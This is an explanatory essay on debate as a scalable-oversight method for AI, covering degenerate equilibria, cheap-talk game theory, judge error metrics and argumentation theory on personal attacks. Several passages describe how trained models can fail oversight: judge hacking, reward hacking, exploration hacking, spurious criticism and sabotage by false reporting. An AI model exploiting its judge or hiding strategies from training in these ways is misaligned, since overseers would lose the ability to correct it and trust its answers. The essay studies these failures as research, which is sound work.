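# Degenerate equilibria in adversarial argument and what they predict for debate-based AI oversight

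## How debate is used to supervise AI systems

Debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge's verdict serves as their training reward. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method. It is one of the main approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system that is better at the task than its supervisor. Much of today's training depends on ratings from people, or from models that stand in for them, and a rater who cannot see that an answer is wrong will reward it.

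In an invented example, two debaters argue about the year a town's cotton mill closed. Both have read the town archive, but the judge has not. Alice answers 1974 and cites a payroll from that spring. Bob answers 1971 and cites a newspaper notice of the closure. Alice replies that the notice concerned only the weaving shed, and Bob replies that the payroll lists only two watchmen. Alice then says that Bob has read the whole notice and is hiding the rest of it, and Bob makes the same accusation about Alice and the payroll. Each calls the other dishonest, and their turns run out.

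The judge could learn something from the first half of this exchange, which identifies two documents and what to look for in each. The second half adds almost nothing, because an honest debater and a liar would make the same accusation against each other. If the judge still has to name a winner, the choice will probably depend on tone or on which year already seemed right.

### The 2018 proposal

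In the game that Irving and his co-authors described, two agents see a question and each states an answer, though both may give the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so whatever one agent gains, the other loses.

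"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, because it is warmer, and a judge who stopped there would choose Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, which would switch the judge to Alaska. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side expects that nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge never sees a full list of considerations for and against each destination, only a single line of argument. The hope is that when both debaters are strong, the line they choose is good evidence about all the lines they left out. Similarly, an amateur watching two professionals play Go can't evaluate the moves but can see who won. A debater who abandons their line of argument loses, so if Alice responds to the point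 about expedited passports by proposing Hawaii, Bob should win.

Irving and colleagues made the potential gain from debate precise with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. In the analogy, the judge is a procedure H that answers yes or no to a question q in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the question. Alone, H can solve the problems in the class P. If one agent may give H a piece of evidence x to check, H can answer questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), which make up the class NP. If an opponent may then reply with y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some x holds up against every possible y. Each further round adds another quantifier. If the number of rounds may also grow polynomially, the game reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which is thought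 to be far larger than NP.

Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a hard question. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She must also say how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. Whatever she says, the count for at least one half is false, and Bob points to that half. Alice splits it again, Bob points again, and after about seven splits they disagree about one number, perhaps 91, which the judge can divide by seven. Bob wins by narrowing the dispute until it reaches a claim the judge can check. In the mill debate, both sides stopped narrowing the dispute after the fourth statement.

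Real debates in ordinary language have no such guarantee, so the proposal relies on its central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." This is an empirical claim, which may hold in some settings and not in others. If it does hold, the hope is that both agents would tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy). The proposal also depends on the hope that ordinary training methods could find such an equilibrium.

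The only formal experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used no language. Two programs could see a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels of it to a judge, a small image classifier that saw nothing else. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. Given six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time, but this fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to name its false digit in advance. Holding the liar to a stated claim therefore helped the honest side considerably, at least here. The result is weaker support for the paper's central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, because the liar could choose which pixels to show but could not forge one, whereas a debater using language can make false statements.

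### The verdict as a reward

It is natural to picture debate as a kind of tribunal, which a user would convene whenever a question was hard. The proposal was for something else. Once training is over, the agent can simply give its answer, and no debate need take place. Google DeepMind's recent experiments work this way too: Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about those experiments, explain that they keep only the first answer at deployment and throw out the rest of the exchange. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's ratings supply the reward.)

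The paper of the same name, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), shows how the reward is calculated. The judge votes eight times on each answer. If six votes go to Alice, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25, and training makes the model slightly more likely to argue in whatever way got the higher reward. A mistaken verdict in a one-off debate gives one person a wrong answer, but training combines the effects of thousands of verdicts. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect random mistakes to cancel out. Systematic mistakes will instead accumulate. If the judge is a little too ready to believe a confident tone, every batch of training slightly rewards a confident tone, and the model learns to use one. Winning by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right is called judge hacking.

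The judge can err by accepting a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) regard wrongful acceptance as more harmful because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas a false rejection only withholds a reward. That seems reasonable when false rejections are occasional, but less so if a critic's accusations lead the judge to reject nearly everything, because good and bad answers then earn the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from.

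Researchers also disagree about what the debaters should do. The 2018 hope was that both would be honest. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, at DeepMind, accept that Bob may lie. They want him to attack Alice's solution as hard as a "highly motivated defense attorney" would, whether or not it is correct, and they care only that Alice's first answer is right. A transcript full of false accusations is therefore a failure by the 2018 standard, but for Brown-Cohen and Kenton it is a failure only if it spoils the reward. The measure that matters to them is answer accuracy, the share of a proposer's answers that are correct, whatever the judge decides.

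### Variants of the protocol

In consultancy, one AI system argues for an answer and no opponent argues against it. In many versions, the judge may question the system. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. If judges do no better with two debaters than with one consultant, adding an opponent doesn't help.

The result of that comparison depends on who picks the sides. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran consultancy and debate with assigned sides, so the consultant argued for the right answer in half the runs and the wrong one in the other half. This imitates the worst case of training on human feedback, where raters cannot tell right from wrong, but they acknowledge that it also makes consultancy easy to beat. In their "open" protocols, the consultant instead chose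 its side, arguing for the answer it would have given anyway. In open debate, one debater chose in the same way and the other had to oppose it. In the 2018 design, both debaters could choose, so they could end up defending the same answer.

In two of the 2026 studies, a proposer offers an answer, a critic assesses or attacks it, and the judge rules only on that answer. In the version that Elasky and colleagues tested, the critic decides whether it agrees before the debate starts, cannot change its position afterwards, and can win alongside the proposer. In the DeepMind version, tested by Kenton and colleagues, the critic's reward is the share of votes the proposer loses. One of their prompts told the critic to confirm correct solutions and object only to material flaws, but it was still rewarded for every rejection, deserved or not. This gives the critic an incentive to find fault with correct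 answers that a critic allowed to agree does not have.

Turns can be simultaneous, with each debater writing a statement before seeing the other's for that round, or sequential, with the second speaker able to respond to the first. Sequential turns give one debater the last word. This made no significant difference to judges' accuracy in the 2024 experiments, but those debaters were prompted models that had not learned through training how valuable an unanswered final statement is. To offset the advantage of speaking last, Irving and colleagues suggested simultaneous turns, or running each debate twice, with the speaking order reversed the second time.

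In self-play, one model plays both sides and learns from the verdicts in both roles. This keeps the two sides about equally strong, which matters because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. It probably also makes any trick that works for one debater soon available to the other, since they are the same model.

### Three ways a debate can decay

The mill debate ended in mirrored accusations, where each side makes the same charge against the other in much the same words. It could also have ended in a goalpost shift, where a debater changes its claim or the standard it demands that the other side meet. When pressed about the weaving shed, Bob might say that by "close" he meant the mill stopped making money, or he might insist that Alice produce a dated photograph of working looms. A third possibility is reductio escalation, where each side draws increasingly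 absurd consequences from the other's position. Alice might say that Bob's reasoning implies no newspaper has ever printed a mistake, and Bob might reply that hers implies no building with a watchman has ever closed.

The 2018 rules discourage some of this. A debater who switches arguments is supposed to lose, and the judge may punish misleading statements once the opponent has exposed them. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* describes a stricter form of the second rule, in which the judge automatically votes against any debater caught in a lie. The reasoning is that if lies are easier to refute than truths, the best debaters will never lie. That experiment dropped the rule. The rule works if the judge can tell a debater who has been caught lying from one who has merely been accused of it. If the judge can't, accusing the opponent of lying becomes the most valuable move for both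 debaters equally.

Someone choosing a protocol needs to know whether these patterns stop the judge from telling right answers from wrong ones. Their presence in a transcript doesn't prove that they do. In the mill debate, the payroll and the newspaper notice are still on the record, and a careful judge might go back to them. The original proposal includes one crude check, which is to ask for the judge's opinion after each statement. If that opinion is still swinging towards whoever spoke last when the debate ends, the method is not working.

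### Why safety arguments need an honest equilibrium

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and her co-authors, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, sketched one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

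1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, meaning that neither debater could do appreciably better with any other policy.
2. In any such equilibrium the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small during deployment, because training continues.
4. The setting is one in which so few errors cannot add up to a disaster.

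Nobody can check the system's answers one by one, so the developer argues indirectly that few of them are wrong. The developer claims that the system plays the debate game about as well as anyone could, and that nobody can play it that well while giving many wrong answers.

A degenerate equilibrium, a stable pair of strategies that leaves the judge with little or no information about who is right, could make either of the first two claims in this argument false. If the rules allow such an equilibrium, claim 2 is false. If the rules are sound but training has become stuck on poor strategies, claim 1 is false, and that could be hard to notice. To check that training has converged, Buhl and colleagues suggest looking for diminishing returns and confirming that the outputs seem roughly reasonable, but two debaters stuck in mutual accusation would also show diminishing returns.

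The sketch's inference that training has found the best play once it stops improving depends mainly on ruling out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that would earn a high reward so that training never reinforces them. The sketch describes the view that this is the main danger as "mostly a hunch", and no one yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking robustly. It concludes that the whole argument is not strong with current techniques.

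*AI Safety via Debate* (2018) had already described one way training could fail. Both agents could learn to be honest and, with no lies left to catch, forget how to catch them, so that one could go back to lying and win for a while. Guan and Hou (2026) reported a worse failure in *When Debate Fails*. They trained language models on prover-estimator debate, the protocol considered in the safety case, in which one side breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other assigns each a probability. In theory this protocol has an honest equilibrium, but training did not reach it. The models drifted into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or gave the judge no information. The experiment started from a model of about a billion parameters and trained it for at most 100 iterations, so it provides little evidence about what a frontier model would do.

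## When an argument stops informing its judge

Two debaters have reached a degenerate equilibrium when each one's strategy is a best reply to the other's, so neither could win more often by changing alone, and the judge's belief after the exchange barely depends on which debater is right, apart from anything the judge knew beforehand. If two debaters trade empty accusations while one of them could do better with evidence, they are not in equilibrium, and further training will probably change their strategies. An equilibrium in which they insult each other at every turn is not degenerate if the judge can still tell from the exchange who is right.

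Bayes' rule makes the condition on the judge's belief exact. Suppose the judge of the mill debate starts out thinking the two dates equally likely, and Alice accuses Bob of hiding part of the newspaper notice. If she would make that accusation in 90% of debates where she is right and 90% where she is wrong, the ratio is 1 and the judge should still think the dates equally likely. If the figures were 90% and 60%, the ratio would be 1.5 and the judge's confidence in Alice should rise from 50% to 60%. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) models a debate this way, adding up the logarithms of these ratios over the debaters' messages. A transcript is uninformative when the total is zero. The judge may still react strongly to it. For example, a judge who always sides with whoever made the last accusation keeps changing their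 mind without learning anything about which date is right.

Two debaters could end up there. The table gives the percentage of debates the honest side wins before a hypothetical judge who tends to believe accusations.

| | Liar argues from documents | Liar accuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest debater argues from documents** | 80 | 40 |
| **Honest debater accuses** | 85 | 50 |

Each debater does better by accusing, whatever the opponent does, so both accuse and the verdict becomes a coin toss. Because the rewards are zero-sum, the debaters can't both gain by behaving well, as they could in a prisoner's dilemma. Only the honest debater would like both to go back to the documents, and it would fall from 50 to 40 if it went back alone.

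### When talk is free

Economists have studied a similar problem since the early 1980s as cheap talk: communication that doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff and that the listener cannot check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced a model in which an informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Such games always have a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages are unrelated to what the sender knows. The sender has no reason to make messages informative if the receiver ignores them all, and the receiver loses nothing by ignoring uninformative messages.

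Whether a better equilibrium exists depends on how closely the sender's and receiver's interests align. Suppose the sender knows a number that could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to guess it exactly, while the sender wants the guess to be 0.1 too high. Exact reports would not be credible, since the sender would inflate them. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course, Wolitzky (2024) gives the most informative equilibrium for this case, in which the sender reveals only whether the number is above or below 0.3. The receiver then guesses 0.65 if it is above and 0.15 if it is below. A sender whose number is exactly 0.3 wants a guess of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by switching messages. As the sender's bias grows, the dividing line moves towards zero, and once the bias reaches 0.25, babbling is the only equilibrium.

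A consultant with an assigned answer is an extreme case, because they want the judge to accept that answer whether or not it is true. Wolitzky lists this case among the games in which every equilibrium is uninformative. So if a consultant's arguments were pure cheap talk, the judge would do just as well without them.

Adding an opponent does not change this as long as the debaters can say anything without penalty and the judge can't check what they say. Chen and colleagues prove that competitive debate also has a babbling equilibrium, in which even an ideal judge does no better than with no debate. A debater's chance of winning depends on what the two sides say and how the judge reacts. If the judge can't check any of it, the strategy that works best for Alice when she is right works just as well when she is wrong.

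Chen and colleagues present this as a worst case. They accept that debate has helped judges in some experiments, and suggest that the debaters in those experiments reached a more informative equilibrium. That explanation is doubtful, at least when both debaters know the answer and the judge's way of reacting is fixed. Kovařík and Carey (2019) point out in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* that every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game gives a player the same expected payoff. If Alice wins half her debates in the babbling equilibrium whether or not she is right, she wins half of them in every other equilibrium too. In the experiments where debate helped, something must have made true claims work better than false ones, most likely evidence the judge could check.

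### When evidence can be checked

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with games of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. In 1986, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied such games with competing parties and found that even a naive decision-maker can reach the right conclusion when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Suppose the full newspaper notice says that only the weaving shed closed in 1971. Bob would rather withhold that sentence, but Alice wants to show it and can. Whenever the judge is about to reach a wrong conclusion, one of the debaters prefers the truth and can produce the document that proves it.

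This is the best theoretical reason to expect debate to work, but it depends on conditions that a real debate may not meet. The debater who is right must have the decisive document, and the judge must be able to read it and see that it is genuine. The argument also fails when an answer has a flaw that neither debater can locate, which is a problem for protocol design.

Another well-known result about opposed experts may seem to apply to debate. In *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Battaglini (2002) proved that two experts can reveal everything they know through cheap talk alone, however large their conflict of interest, if the question has more than one dimension. His 1999 draft opens with the 1977 congressional hearings on the Clean Air Act, where environmental groups testified about health and the car industry testified about jobs. Between them, they conveyed a good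 deal of information. In the model, each expert reports only on matters where they have no reason to mislead, and the two reports together cover the whole question.

The proof requires that the experts' biases not lie along the same line. Two debaters' biases do, because they want opposite verdicts and care about nothing else. In a simpler scheme from the same literature, the receiver punishes both experts whenever their reports disagree. A zero-sum reward cannot do that, because whatever hurts one debater helps the other. The scheme also fails if experts sometimes make honest mistakes.

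If rewards are not zero-sum, both debaters can lose, but then the choice of equilibrium matters again. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a forum essay, proposes giving a debater one point for a rebuttal that convinces the judge and taking two points from the opponent. Honesty is then stable, because a debater who lies would lose two points to a true rebuttal and does better to concede. But suppose every argument, true or false, also has a false rebuttal that would convince the judge. Honest play is still an equilibrium, since an honest opponent won't use such a rebuttal. Other equilibria also appear, because true arguments are no safer than lies against an opponent who might use one.

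Refusing to argue can also be an equilibrium. In *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025) modelled pairs of debaters who want true beliefs but dislike changing their minds, with no judge. In all four settings they tabulated, one equilibrium was for both debaters to refuse to argue, since neither can argue alone. Each is then left with half their beliefs true, no better than guessing.

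This is why the safety case needs accurate answers in every equilibrium. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) sets the same standard for a successful protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a protocol with a stronger guarantee, in which honest play is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob can always beat a dishonest Alice, but how he should do it depends on her strategy, possibly in a complicated way, so he has more to learn.

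### Questions that defeat even an ideal judge

Kovařík and Carey asked which questions a debate can settle when nobody lies and the judge calculates without error. In their model, the world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the debate is about a quantity that depends on them. Each debater answers with a number. They then take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N. The judge starts with accurate beliefs about how likely each possible world is, updates them correctly on every feature revealed, and arrives at an estimate. A debater's score is how much closer their answer is to that estimate than their opponent's. Lying would not help a debater, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could test that feature.

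If the answer depends on at most N features, the debate reaches the correct answer, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. When the answer depends on N + 1 features, the result can be as wrong as possible.

Suppose the question is whether the mill passed all ten of its safety inspections. It did, but the judge starts by treating each inspection as a coin toss. Each debater has six turns. The honest one shows six passes, and the other presents irrelevant facts about the roof. The judge still doesn't know the results of the other four inspections, so the judge puts the probability that the mill passed all ten at (1/2)^4, or 1/16. Both debaters do best by answering 1/16, although the correct answer is 1. If the mill had failed an inspection, a debater could have proved it in a single turn.

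That asymmetry also suggests a remedy, which is to make the judge more suspicious. The judge in the model takes each fact at face value and never asks why a debater chose it. A more suspicious judge would reason that the opponent could have won at once by revealing a failed inspection, and so must have talked about the roof because no inspection had failed. Debate relies on the same inference when it settles the number of primes up to 100 by checking a single number. The inference is safe only if the opponent is good at finding failures.

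Other questions stay undecided until the last turn. Suppose the judge must say whether the mill failed an odd or an even number of its ten inspections. Any result still unknown could reverse the answer, so a judge who thinks each inspection was equally likely to be a pass or a failure stays at 50% until the last result is revealed. A judge who expects failures to be rare does worse. If the mill failed all ten, each revealed failure moves this judge from near certainty of one answer to near certainty of the other, and whoever speaks last wins.

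A debater can also stall. Bob reveals that the clerk who kept the payroll was convicted of forgery, and the judge's confidence in Alice collapses. Alice uses her next turn to show that a court quashed the conviction. The judge's confidence returns to its earlier level, but Alice has one fewer turn to make her own case. In a harsher version, each objection takes several turns to answer, and the debate ends when the judge runs out of patience and goes with a first impression. The model doesn't include accusations of bad faith, but they probably work similarly in ordinary-language debates, because calling someone a liar takes much less time than disproving the charge.

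Kovařík and Carey derive a simple test from this, which is to run the debate in both speaking orders and compare the judge's estimates. A large gap means that at least one estimate is far from the truth. If the estimates are 0.3 and 0.7, for example, at least one must be off by 0.2 or more. The estimates can also agree and still be wrong, as in the question about ten inspections, where the judge's estimate is 1/16 in either order.

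In the model, debate works better on questions where each fact is an independent piece of evidence. Each debater then presents their strongest evidence, the order makes no difference, and the remaining error depends on how much evidence each side has left to present. Debate also does well when some features matter much less than others. If each feature can affect the answer only half as much as the one before, and each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, 16 turns per debater are enough to reduce the error to a sixteenth of the answer's possible range.

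### Three separate failures

A protocol can fail in the exchange, in the verdict, or in the answers the system gives after training, and none of these failures guarantees the others.

The mill debate was a poor exchange that might still have ended in the right verdict. A good exchange can also end in the wrong one. For example, Bob might correctly narrow the dispute over primes to the number 91, and the judge might still rule wrongly because they believe that 91 is prime.

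Experiments by Chen and colleagues show why the exchange and the verdict are worth keeping separate. They asked models to find errors in other models' work and scored them out of 100, with extra weight on catching every error. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, scored 82 alone. When it debated DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, and also acted as judge, the score fell to 25. Babbling can't explain this drop, because a judge who ignored an empty exchange would still have scored about 82. The transcripts must have misled the judge, and Chen and colleagues found overconfident claims and invented evidence in them. These debaters were following prompts and had not trained against each other, so the result does not show where training would lead.

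Answers can improve even when verdicts are bad, as in an experiment Kenton and colleagues mention, where a critic learned to win with spurious criticisms while the proposer's answers got better. Good verdicts also don't guarantee good answers. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) point out that this kind of training can only make a model produce more of what it already produces sometimes, so if the model never gets a question right, even a perfect judge has no correct answer to reward.

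### Measuring the judge

When a judge accepts or rejects a single answer, there are four possible results. The judge can accept a right answer (a true positive, TP) or a wrong one (a false positive, FP), and can reject a wrong answer (a true negative, TN) or a right one (a false negative, FN). A false negative is the same thing as a false rejection. The obvious summary is accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, but it can mislead when most answers are right or most are wrong. Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient instead:

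MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The measure is 1 when every verdict is correct, 0 when verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 when every verdict is wrong. The researchers chose it because it uses all four counts and falls whether the judge becomes too lenient or too harsh. They define reward hacking as a decline in this measure during training.

In this example, 70 of 100 answers are right. A sound judge accepts 60 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones. When a critic attacks every answer, the same judge accepts only 14 right answers and 2 wrong ones. The last row of the table adds a judge who accepts every answer without reading it. For this judge, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is conventionally treated as 0.

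| | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sound judge** | 60 | 5 | 85% | 0.66 |
| **Same judge, critic attacks everything** | 14 | 2 | 42% | 0.17 |
| **Accepts everything** | 70 | 30 | 70% | 0 |

The judge who reads nothing is much more accurate than the judge under attack. But the coefficient correctly ranks the judge under attack higher, because only that judge distinguishes right answers from wrong ones at all.

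The critic also damages the judge's rejections much more than its acceptances. It has raised the number of false rejections from 10 to 56, and a rejection is now very weak evidence of an error, since a third of rejected answers are wrong, against 30% of all answers. Of the 16 answers that the judge accepts, 14 are right (88%, compared with 92% for the sound judge). Someone who needed a few reliable answers and could discard the rest might hardly notice the critic, but the judge would be almost useless for identifying errors.

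Training depends on right answers earning more than wrong ones. They still do, because the judge under attack accepts 20% of right answers and 7% of wrong ones. Rad and colleagues analyse the difference between these two rates, known as Youden's index, for a common training method that compares several attempts at the same question. In their theoretical model, wrong answers gradually die out if the index is positive and take over if it is negative. If it is zero, the model being trained drifts. Here the attack lowers the index from 0.69 to 0.13, which is still positive.

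Learning would be slower, however. The method divides each reward by the spread of rewards among the attempts, and after that adjustment the advantage of a right answer is about a quarter of what it was. If the method compared eight attempts at a time and the judge gave each a single vote, the judge would reject all eight in about a quarter of the groups, and the model would learn nothing from those groups. The sound judge would give all eight the same verdict about 3% of the time.

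Real training has a limited budget, so slower learning can also produce a worse final model. Rad and colleagues used deliberately corrupted rewards to train a small model to write Python. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verdicts, reports that at an index of 0.3 the model solved 16.0% of problems when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances. With clean rewards, it solved 20.8%.

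A positive index is reassuring only if the judge's errors are random. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to include the word, and the share of problems it solved fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The same could happen in the example above if the two wrong answers the judge accepted share a phrase that always persuades the judge. An answer with the phrase would always be accepted, while a right answer without it would have a one in five chance, so the proposer would gain far more by learning the phrase than by being right.

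## Judging when each side accuses the other

In the mill debate, Alice and Bob argued about when the mill closed until Alice said that Bob was hiding the rest of the notice. After that, they argued about each other. Argumentation theorists, who study how people reason together in conversation, often describe this as a shift from one type of dialogue to another. Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe distinguished six main types in 1995, which *Dialogue Types And Argumentative Behaviors* (2014) lists as persuasion, inquiry, information seeking, negotiation, deliberation and eristic dialogue. The typical eristic dialogue is the quarrel, in which each person tries to hurt the other by any means, fair or not. *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies* (1992), a paper from Walton's work with Krabbe, explains several fallacies as shifts between types of dialogue, including the ad hominem, in which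 someone attacks the arguer instead of answering the argument.

The idea of a shift in goals describes people better than trained debaters. Two colleagues may start out wanting to settle a question and end up wanting to hurt each other. Alice and Bob were rewarded only for winning, so that was their goal from their first statements. To win, they will cite documents or accuse each other, depending on which works better on the judge.

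Personal attacks come in three traditional forms. A direct attack calls the opponent ignorant, stupid or dishonest. An indirect attack says that the opponent has a hidden motive. The "you too" reply, or tu quoque, points out that the opponent does what they object to. In a sample dialogue from *The (Un)Reasonableness Of Ad Hominem Fallacies* (1998), one speaker advises the other to eat less chocolate because of its effect on their weight, and the other answers that the adviser's own stomach is getting bigger. The answer may be true, but it doesn't make chocolate any less fattening. Whataboutism is the political version of this reply.

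Bob's accusation about the payroll was a "you too" reply. It was somewhat relevant because Alice had implied that she was more trustworthy than Bob, and evidence that she also hid things would undermine that claim. But it had no bearing on the year the mill closed.

### When an accusation is a legitimate argument

Some accusations do help settle the question. Pragma-dialectics gives the most detailed account of which ones. The theory treats argument as a procedure for resolving a difference of opinion, and fallacies as breaches of that procedure's rules. Under its freedom rule, neither party may prevent the other from stating or questioning a view. A personal attack breaks this rule when it is meant to disqualify the opponent from being heard at all.

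Garssen (2008), in *Seemingly unreasonable Ad hominem fallacies and legitimate personal attacks*, describes two situations in which a personal attack breaks no rule. The first is when the opponent's character is the subject of the argument. The second is when the opponent has offered their own authority as a reason to believe something, which entitles the other side to ask whether they are an expert in the relevant field. Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2009), in *Fallacies and Judgments of Reasonableness*, apply the same reasoning to witnesses, whose reliability is open to question if an argument depends on their testimony.

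Garssen's main example is a Dutch television row from 2007. A journalist said that a well-known lawyer had behaved immorally by representing two clients who were enemies. This personal attack was legitimate because the lawyer's conduct was the subject. The lawyer answered that the journalist was a mere quizmaster who knew nothing about such matters. That was a fallacy by Garssen's test, because the journalist had never claimed any legal expertise. Nobody on the programme objected. Garssen thinks fallacious attacks often pass unnoticed because they look like fair questions about expertise.

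Far more accusations meet the test in AI debate than in ordinary argument. The judge of the mill debate has not read the archive, so whenever Bob describes the newspaper notice without quoting it, he is asking the judge to take his word as a witness, and Alice may properly challenge it. But an accusation that meets the test is relevant, not necessarily true, and a liar can make one as easily as anyone else. Detail helps the judge. If Alice says "Bob left out the next sentence, which says that only the weaving shed closed" rather than "Bob is hiding something", the judge knows where to look and what would prove her wrong.

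### Arguments about whether a move was fair

Once Alice has accused Bob of leaving out a sentence, they may start to argue about whether the omission mattered, and then about whether Alice should have raised it. In *Metadialogues*, Krabbe (2002) calls a dialogue about another dialogue a metadialogue. His modern example is a 2002 meeting of the International Whaling Commission in Japan. The members were supposed to discuss whaling, but they argued about whether to readmit Iceland, which wanted to rejoin with a reservation about the whaling ban. Norway said that refusing would be illegal, and the chairman would not allow a vote. The delegates then argued about how to conduct that argument, mostly by shouting "yes" and "no".

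Each such dispute can give rise to another about how to conduct it, and nothing in the idea of a metadialogue stops the regress. Banning them would be no better, since a debater would then have no defence against foul play. Krabbe proposes a set of rules to discourage frivolous challenges without forbidding honest ones:

- Whoever challenges a move must prove that the rules did not allow it.
- If the challenge succeeds, the other party withdraws the move and may replace it, but may not respond by challenging the challenger's own previous move.
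- If the challenge fails, the move stands and the challenger must return to the original subject.
- The loser pays the costs of the side argument.

In an AI debate, the penalty could be turns or words deducted from the loser's allowance. The second rule is especially useful against mirrored accusations, because Bob would have to answer the charge about the notice and could not fall back on "you too" if he lost.

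Krabbe admits that a determined opponent who is about to lose a dispute about fairness can get around the rules by starting another, one level higher, before the loss becomes apparent. His only advice for dealing with such a person is to walk away. He also considers setting a level above which no challenges are allowed, which he thinks has "a ring of dogmatism" for humans but "may work for machines". A debate protocol can easily impose such a limit by allowing one challenge, one answer and then a ruling. This guarantees that the argument about fairness ends, but the ruling can't be more reliable than the judge's means of checking the charge.

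### How conversations turn hostile

Wikipedia editors argue about sources and fairness on each article's discussion page, and some of these arguments end in abuse. In *Conversations Gone Awry*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018) collected 1,270 conversations from these pages and paired them. Both conversations in a pair took place on the same page and started politely, but one ended with a personal attack and the other stayed civil.

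Conversations that later turned nasty were more likely to have a direct question, or a sentence beginning with "you", in their first two comments. Those that stayed civil more often had greetings, thanks or hedges such as "it seems". When the future attacker had started the conversation, the person who replied also used "you" unusually often, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as pushing back and perhaps escalating. Volunteers who read only the opening exchanges from 100 pairs of conversations were right 72% of the time about which one would turn nasty, and the best statistical model was right 64.9% of the time on the full set. The study is correlational, so it does not show that a softer opening would have prevented the attacks. An editor who is already angry may write more bluntly.

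Later work suggests that tension is a poor guide to how a conversation will end. In *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on conversations from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. After each comment, the models updated their forecasts of whether the conversation would break down. The most accurate, a small open model from 2024, was right about 71% of conversations but raised a false alarm in 34% of those that stayed civil. In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) attribute many false alarms to the assumption that a conversation's course is already fixed. They substantially reduced false alarms without losing accuracy by separating the decision to raise an alarm from the estimate of how likely a breakdown was.

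A protocol that ended every debate at the first hostile remark would therefore probably cut off many that were about to recover. It would also address the wrong problem, because these studies measure civility rather than who was right, and a courteous debate can still give the judge no useful information.

### What personal attacks do to an audience

People with no training in argument dislike overt personal attacks. Van Eemeren and colleagues gave 92 Dutch secondary-school pupils 48 short dialogues set at home, in politics and in science, and asked them to rate how reasonable the second speaker's reply was on a scale from 1 to 7. There were twelve replies of each type: direct attacks, indirect attacks, "you too" replies and sound arguments. Garssen's summary of this and the project's other experiments reports that people consistently condemned direct attacks and accepted sound moves. Further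 tests indicated that they objected to the attacks as arguments and not merely as bad manners.

This is mildly encouraging for debate with human judges, but the pupils had an easier task than a debate judge because they were told to assume that both speakers were telling the truth. In one of the sound dialogues, a scientist claims impeccable integrity, and the other speaker replies that he has twice been caught tampering with his results. That reply is fair if the accusation is true, which the pupils could take for granted but a debate judge would have to work out.

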